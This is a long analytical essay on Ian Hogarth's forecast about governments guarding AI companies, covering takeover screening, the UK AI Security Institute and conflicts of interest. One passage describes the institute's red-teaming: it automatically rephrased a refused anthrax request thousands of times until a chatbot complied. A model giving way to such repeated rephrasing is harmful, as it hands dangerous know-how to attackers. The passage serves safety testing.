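Hogarth thought the government would do nothing to keep five British companies: Graphcore, Darktrace, Prowler, Ocado and Benevolent. Graphcore and Darktrace are the best tests of this view. In 2024 the American private equity firm Thoma Bravo bought Darktrace for about $5.3 billion, and Japan's SoftBank bought Graphcore.

Neither sale appears in the UK Government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), a running list whose update log reaches April 2026. The log omits a few of the earliest orders, but both sales came later, so the government seems to have allowed them without conditions. It does not have to publish clearances, so it may have examined either deal closely before approving it.

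Hogarth's "At present, nothing" still described the outcome for Darktrace six years later, although Parliament had by then given ministers the power to intervene. Graphcore is a harder case for supporters of a block, because the company was short of money and had found few customers for its chips. If ministers had forbidden the sale, it would have needed another rescuer, much as an independent DeepMind would have needed someone to pay for its computers.

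The other three companies are less informative. Ocado had been listed in London since 2010, so it was no longer a start-up in 2018. BenevolentAI listed in Amsterdam in 2022 and lost most of its value. Prowler, renamed Secondmind, stayed small.

### A narrower definition of AI

Britain is also about to narrow its takeover notification rules for AI, which can currently cover a company that merely uses AI in its business. In March 2026 the government decided to cover only companies that create or modify AI systems themselves, according to the UK Government's *National Security and Investment Act (Notifiable Acquisition) (Specification of Qualifying Entities) Regulations* (2026), its response to a consultation. The change would mostly exclude companies that use AI licensed from others or make only routine adjustments to it.

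The change needs secondary legislation, which ministers promised for later in 2026. Mitchell and colleagues described the reform as in "hiatus" in July, just before a change of prime minister. BCLP still listed it as forthcoming on 8 September, so the old definition was still law then.

The rules would still cover companies that create AI systems, such as DeepMind. Some respondents had asked for a threshold based on computing power, but that is not among the changes the government accepted. Such a threshold might have exempted the young DeepMind, whose value in 2014 lay in its staff. The wider package, which also covers sectors such as water and semiconductors, would have little effect on the workload. Taylor Wessing (2026) cites a government estimate that ranges from 10 fewer notifications a year to 35 more.

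### The United States, France and Germany

The American government has become more willing to undo finished deals. In January 2026 President Trump ordered HieFo, an American photonics company, to give up assets it had bought from the aerospace and defence specialist Emcore in 2024 for only $3 million. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the order described HieFo as controlled by a Chinese citizen and gave it 180 days to sell. Cleary Trade Watch's *President Trump Issues Order Requiring HieFo Corporation to Divest Ownership* (2026) connects the order to a policy of limiting Chinese access to advanced technology, including through purchases that the screening committee did not review at the time. The assets were chip technology, so the order continues the pattern of the Aixtron and Qualcomm cases more than it confirms a forecast about AI.

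France added AI to its screening rules from the start of 2019, as it had announced in January 2018. BCLP reports 417 French filings in 2025, up from 392 the year before, and 339 in Germany, a rise of about 30%. More buyers now have to ask permission in both countries, but these figures don't measure how often ministers refuse or how many of the companies work on AI.

### China, Meta and Manus

The clearest case of a blocked AI takeover came on 27 April 2026, when China ordered Meta, the American owner of Facebook, to unwind its purchase of Manus. Manus makes an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as research with little supervision. A Chinese team developed the agent before the company moved to Singapore. Meta agreed to buy Manus in December 2025 for roughly $2 billion. In January 2026 China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules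 on export controls, technology exports and overseas investment.

By then, the deal was legally an American company's purchase of a Singaporean one. But the commerce ministry was asking about technology leaving China, and relocating does not exempt a company from those questions. Other founders in China presumably learned that moving a company abroad does not free it to sell itself to an American buyer.

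Other governments also claim power over takeovers of foreign companies. The United States had already intervened in the takeover of Aixtron, and the British Act covers a foreign company if it operates in Britain or supplies goods or services to people there. Manus stands out because the deal closely resembled Google's purchase of DeepMind. A rich American technology company was again buying a young AI company with foreign roots, but this time China prohibited the deal.

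The two cases differ in the government involved. Britain is an American ally, whereas China is America's main rival and already had its own national champions. Blocking Meta did China far less diplomatic harm than blocking Google would have done Britain.

Carrying out an order to undo a purchase also takes longer than issuing it. FTDI's buyer took its 80.2% stake in December 2021. The British government called the deal in for review almost two years later and ordered a sale a year after that. The buyer challenged the order in the High Court and lost, and ministers approved a new owner only in July 2026. A buyer may gain much of the knowledge held in a company's software and staff long before it sells the shares.

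China was also reported in November 2026 to have blocked SoftBank's purchase of the robotics business of ABB, a Swiss engineering company. That would be a reversal of the Kuka affair, but its significance depends on which law China used. Competition authorities in many countries review foreign mergers when the companies have large local sales, and a refusal under competition law would be poor evidence of AI nationalism, even if politics influenced it. The case should carry much less weight than Manus.

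### Deals that never reach a decision

Lists of prohibited deals leave out those that buyers abandoned. In the three years to March 2026, buyers withdrew from 19 British deals after the government called them in for review (ten in the first year, five in the second and four in the third), while the government prohibited two. Some buyers will have withdrawn because officials made it clear that the deal would be blocked, and others because they could not agree on a price or secure financing. The annual figures do not distinguish between these cases.

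Government scrutiny may also deter offers before they are made. The share of British call-ins involving Chinese investors fell from 41% to 30% over the same three years, and Baker McKenzie suggests that this may reflect less appetite to invest under the Act rather than a softer government. American companies interested in AI laboratories in London or Paris might likewise look elsewhere if they expected trouble. The public record therefore probably understates how much protection there is, but possible deterrence is not evidence for the forecast, because the record would look the same if American buyers had never been discouraged.

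### How the forecast did

Hogarth's forecast concerned the last four of the nine actions on his list.

- **Blocking acquisitions.** Right about the direction. Britain and France now screen purchases of AI companies by law, and China has forbidden a major one. Britain has yet to prohibit the sale of an AI company.
- **Blocking investment.** Partly right. Britain can stop a stake of just over 25%, and American policy is aimed at Chinese money in advanced technology. But none of the eight British prohibitions stopped a minority investment in an AI firm.
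- **Blocking partnerships.** Also partly right. The Manchester licence was one British case. Another was a joint venture between Versarien and a Chinese firm, which ministers blocked in August 2025, as Fearns, Entwisle and Murdoch (2025), in *UK Blocks Transfer of Graphene Assets on National Security Grounds*, describe. Neither involved an AI company.
- **Nationalisation.** There is no known case of a government taking over a leading AI company.

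Hogarth was most accurate about the reversal of purchases, which he mentioned almost in passing. In the FTDI, HieFo and Manus deals, a government ordered the buyer to undo a completed purchase. His more modest prediction, that politicians would start to question such sales, has clearly come true.

The eight British prohibitions and the HieFo order are hard to credit to Hogarth's theory. Someone who had never thought about AI would have foreseen all of them in 2018 just by expecting governments to keep withholding chips and other sensitive technology from China and Russia. China's decision on Manus, which that person would not have foreseen, is therefore most of the evidence for the distinctive part of Hogarth's forecast, that states would guard AI companies because they are AI companies.

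## Hogarth's government role and later views

Hogarth joined the British government in June 2023, five years after the essay. His job was to find out how dangerous the most advanced AI models were, most of which were made by American companies. It did not involve preventing foreign takeovers of AI companies.

### The race in 2018 and in 2023

Two months earlier, the Financial Times had published Hogarth's essay *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. By "God-like AI" he meant a superintelligent computer that could develop by itself and transform the world. A 2023 Longreads piece of the same title quotes his warning that it "could be a force beyond our control or understanding" and might destroy the human race. He asked companies to collaborate instead of competing, accept some government oversight, and invest more in alignment, which is research on making AI do what people intend. According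 to a column reposted by Today in the Markets, he also wanted legislators to question the heads of the laboratories under oath. He proposed an international agency, modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, to research artificial general intelligence and so end the race between private companies.

Both essays describe a race that brings powerful AI closer. In 2018 Hogarth expected states to speed up AI development by spending heavily on it. By 2023 the race was between privately funded companies, and no state had spent close to what he had imagined. AI development had sped up as he predicted, but not for the reason he gave, which counts somewhat against the 2018 theory.

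Hogarth's fears had also changed. The 2018 essay was mostly about instability between countries and the dependence of those without AI companies, while the 2023 essay was about losing control of the technology itself, a danger that does not depend on who owns the laboratory. The CERN-like agency resembles the international body he had hoped for in 2018, but his short-term advice to smaller countries is harder to reconcile with his later concern. If racing is the danger, a government-backed British laboratory adds another competitor. Hogarth could reply that a country with a strong laboratory has more say in slowing the others down, but he relied on the same claim in 2018 with little support.

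### From sovereign capability to testing

Later in April 2023, the government announced the £100 million Foundation Model Taskforce. A stated aim was to give Britain a "sovereign capability" in foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI systems on which other companies build products. By June, when ITPro's *Who is Ian Hogarth, the UK's new leader for AI safety?* introduced Hogarth as the new chair, the Taskforce's work was research into AI safety.

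In between, the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind in Downing Street. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the institute that Hogarth now chairs to that meeting. Sunak recalled the three men saying that progress was surprising even them. DeepMind's presence in London may therefore have given Britain some influence, even under American ownership.

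The £100 million was also enough to pay for a team to examine OpenAI's models, but not to build a British competitor to OpenAI. It was well under what Hogarth thought DeepMind alone would have needed to stay independent until 2018, and the cost of training a leading model had risen a great deal since then.

Hogarth had to build that team almost from nothing. In the Taskforce's progress reports he wrote that the department had only one full-time researcher on frontier AI (the most advanced general-purpose models) when he arrived. By the end of October 2023 he put the team's combined research experience at 150 years, up from 50 in early September. A few senior professors can add decades to that total, so it is a flattering measure, but the team did grow. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile promised early or priority access to their models for safety research, though no law required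 them to keep the promise.

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park, Sunak announced that the Taskforce, by then called the Frontier AI Taskforce, would become the AI Safety Institute. The ministerial foreword to *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a paper from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, called the release of ChatGPT "a Sputnik moment for humanity". The phrase comes from the Cold War space race, but here it describes all of humanity being caught off guard by its own invention.

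The government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. According to SC Media UK's *AI Safety Institute Takes New Name to Include Security*, the new name was meant to reflect a focus on risks such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, fraud and child sexual abuse. In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, the AI Now Institute interpreted the AI Security Institute's new partnership with the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory as a turn towards defence. It warned that advanced models have security weaknesses that make them risky to use in national security work.

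By mid-2026 the AI Security Institute reported funding of £66 million a year, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing power. Its American counterpart was due to receive about $10 million that year. The British institute's £66 million is about $88 million at the exchange rate The New York Times uses, or roughly 70% of what Hogarth thought an independent DeepMind would have needed per year, on average, between 2014 and 2018. Leading laboratories now cost far more than DeepMind did then, so the institute's budget could not fund one.

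A typical test starts with a request that a model should refuse. In one test described by The New York Times, four experts asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used a program to send it thousands of variations of the question until it answered. The institute then tells the company what worked, the company tries to fix the problem, and the testers may try again. The testers have found serious gaps in the safeguards of every leading model they have examined. They took about six hours to get hacking advice from a new version of ChatGPT.

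### Is Hogarth still the chair?

Hogarth was probably still chair in December 2026, although the latest clear evidence is from June. DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, an official register, lists successive terms from June 2023, the last ending on 9 December 2025. He evidently stayed on, because The New York Times called him chair in May 2026 and the institute's website still did in June.

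The institute's leadership around Hogarth has since changed. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reports that Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, became its director in August. In September the government made Jade Leung, until then the institute's chief technology officer, vice-chair. The Cabinet Office's announcement, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), does not name the chair, and neither appointment came with news of a new chair.

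Leung also became security adviser to the AI Taskforce, which is separate from Hogarth's similarly named taskforce. The government set it up in July 2026 under Patrick Vallance. Civil Service World's *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce* (2026) reports that he presented it as a sign of commitment to the opportunities of AI.

### A seat at the table without a laboratory

Hogarth argued in 2018 that strength in AI would earn Britain a credible seat in international negotiations over the technology. The institute shows how much of that influence Britain can get from expertise alone.

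The best evidence in its favour comes from April 2026, when Anthropic held its new model Mythos back from the public because of its hacking ability. The institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Germany's cybersecurity agency had talks with Anthropic but no direct access, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*. Neither Britain nor Germany owned a leading laboratory, so the institute's skill probably explains much of the difference. Britain's close intelligence ties with Washington may also have helped.

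Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from the institute, and that she planned to work with France, Germany and Canada. The Trump administration was considering rules for vetting models that partly resembled the British approach.

But the institute has no regulatory power, and companies decide what British officials see. According to The New York Times, the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train their best models, but the institute advertises "privileged access to their development approaches". Both may be true if companies explain their general methods and withhold the details.

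In September, Anthropic refused to share Mythos 5.1 with the institute, leaving it out of pre-release tests for the first time, ITPro reports, while similar American organisations got access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) describes British fears that only Washington would review advanced AI in future. The campaigner Ed Newton-Rex argues in The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* that a body dependent on volunteers "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing compulsory. Preston Byrne, an American lawyer, instead blamed British regulation of online speech. If companies or Washington took the same view, Britain could lose access over disputes unrelated to safety.

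The government replied that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. One withheld model does not establish a policy of withholding them. Owning DeepMind would not have let Britain force Anthropic to hand over a model, but it would have given Britain something to trade for access. A law could go further by making tests a condition of selling a model in Britain, though a company might then release its models there late or not at all.

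In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister, Narayan (2026) compared the present with the creation of the factory inspectorate in 1833. Parliament had already passed laws to protect child workers, but they achieved little until the state had people able to enforce them. The comparison overstates the institute's powers, because the first four inspectors had a legal right to enter any mill. Britain has now built the expertise but has yet to pass the law, although Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

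The institute has more influence over what governments discuss. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read a parliamentary committee part of a letter from the institute, which warned, while stressing its own uncertainty, that AI could outpace people's ability to control it. Burnham wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a compact on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Two days before reading the letter, he had spoken to Amodei and Hassabis. Burnham was now giving the warning that Hogarth had given in 2023, with the backing of the institute Hogarth helped to found. But Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, points out that Britain needs the United States and China to join in. Testing other people's models can get Britain a hearing with both countries,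 but it gives Britain very little leverage over either.

### Buying from British winners

Hogarth continued to make the economic part of his 2018 argument while in government. In a 2024 essay for the Financial Times, he discussed the prospect of a European technology company worth a trillion dollars. In a January 2026 interview with The Sunday Times, he called Britain's failure to see DeepMind's importance "tragic" and urged the government to buy from a few British winners.

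"Tragic" is a firmer judgement than anything in the 2018 essay, which left the question of a block open. But it concerns recognising DeepMind's value, which a government can do without forbidding the company's sale. The remedy he proposed, that the state become a major customer of domestic champions, was also milder than a veto. It was the fifth of the nine state actions he listed in 2018, ahead of all those that restrict foreigners.

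State purchasing would have done little for DeepMind, which had nothing to sell in 2014. It would have helped Graphcore much more, since a large government order might have kept the company from needing a foreign buyer to rescue it. The risks are that public services end up with a worse product because it is British, and that a company designs for the government instead of the world market. Officials would also have to identify the few winners early, which they had failed to do with DeepMind.

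British policy in 2026 moved some way towards Hogarth's views. The government's Sovereign AI unit invests in British AI companies, and ministers promised such companies £500 million. In 2018 Hogarth thought the same sum far too small for Britain's whole AI effort. It is more than the £400 million that DeepMind sold for in 2014, but less than 0.1 per cent of the value of a trillion-dollar company. The unit can help companies through their early years, but it cannot outbid an American buyer for one that succeeds.

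Critics object to the aim of these plans as well as the amount. Matt Davies argued in the AI Now Institute chapter, before the plans existed, that pursuing national champions misdirects British policy, and his criticism applies to them too. Buying from a few favoured companies could repeat the mistake, but it could also help correct it if hospitals and councils end up using tools that work. The objection is therefore strongest where the state buys something mainly to help the seller grow.

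Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, has argued that Britain should not try to outbuild the United States or China. The government seems to agree, since its £1.1 billion hardware plan is meant to secure a strong position in one part of the supply chain, which does not require matching another country's total spending. Hogarth's ambition for a trillion-dollar company is harder to reconcile with Chatham House's advice, because such a company would almost certainly have to beat American or Chinese rivals globally.

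### Plural and conflicts of interest

Hogarth is a partner at Plural, a venture capital firm that invests in young European technology companies, and he kept that job when he became chair. So he publicly advises the government on AI while earning his living from the kind of companies he wants it to support.

According to the register, four of his investments fell directly within the Taskforce's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. He gave up his shares in the first three. He also gave up his shares in the AI company Faculty, although the department had not required this. The department fixed the sale prices at the shares' value on the date he became chair, so that he could not profit from later events. He arranged to receive no personal gain from his Stability AI shares.

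Hogarth called the decision "expensive" but right. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and The New York Times reported in May 2026 that it might soon be worth $900 billion. That would be a 225-fold rise, although each original share would have gained less because the company has since issued many new ones.

He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he has a financial interest, and not to share what he learns as chair with his outside businesses. At Plural, he takes no part in decisions to buy or sell stakes in companies directly within the institute's scope. He gives up any direct economic interest in those companies, except for holdings in a collective fund where he is only a minority, passive investor.

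These rules deal well with the most obvious danger, that the chair could profit from the companies his staff test. They do less about the knowledge he gains in the role. Someone who hears early what the next models can do also learns something about which industries they will disrupt, and a promise not to share this cannot stop it from influencing how he judges a start-up outside the institute's scope.

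The rules also don't cover public advocacy. In February 2025 the register listed Hogarth as a director of Oriole Networks, which develops optical networks for AI data centres, and as chair of the quantum software firm Phasecraft. If the state spent more on British technology, it might well buy from companies like these. There is no evidence that Hogarth influenced the 2026 spending plans for their benefit, and his interests are on the public record. But he is an interested party when he urges ministers to buy from British winners, so his advice should be judged on its arguments.

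Members of Parliament have begun to ask whether stepping back from particular decisions is enough to manage a conflict of interest. In 2026 Matt Clifford, an early admirer of Hogarth's essay who had since advised the prime minister on AI, took a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research. In a letter that September, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called this "a clear conflict of interest". She asked the government whether any conflict would be too serious to manage through recusal. Hogarth's case is milder because he sold his Anthropic shares when he entered government.
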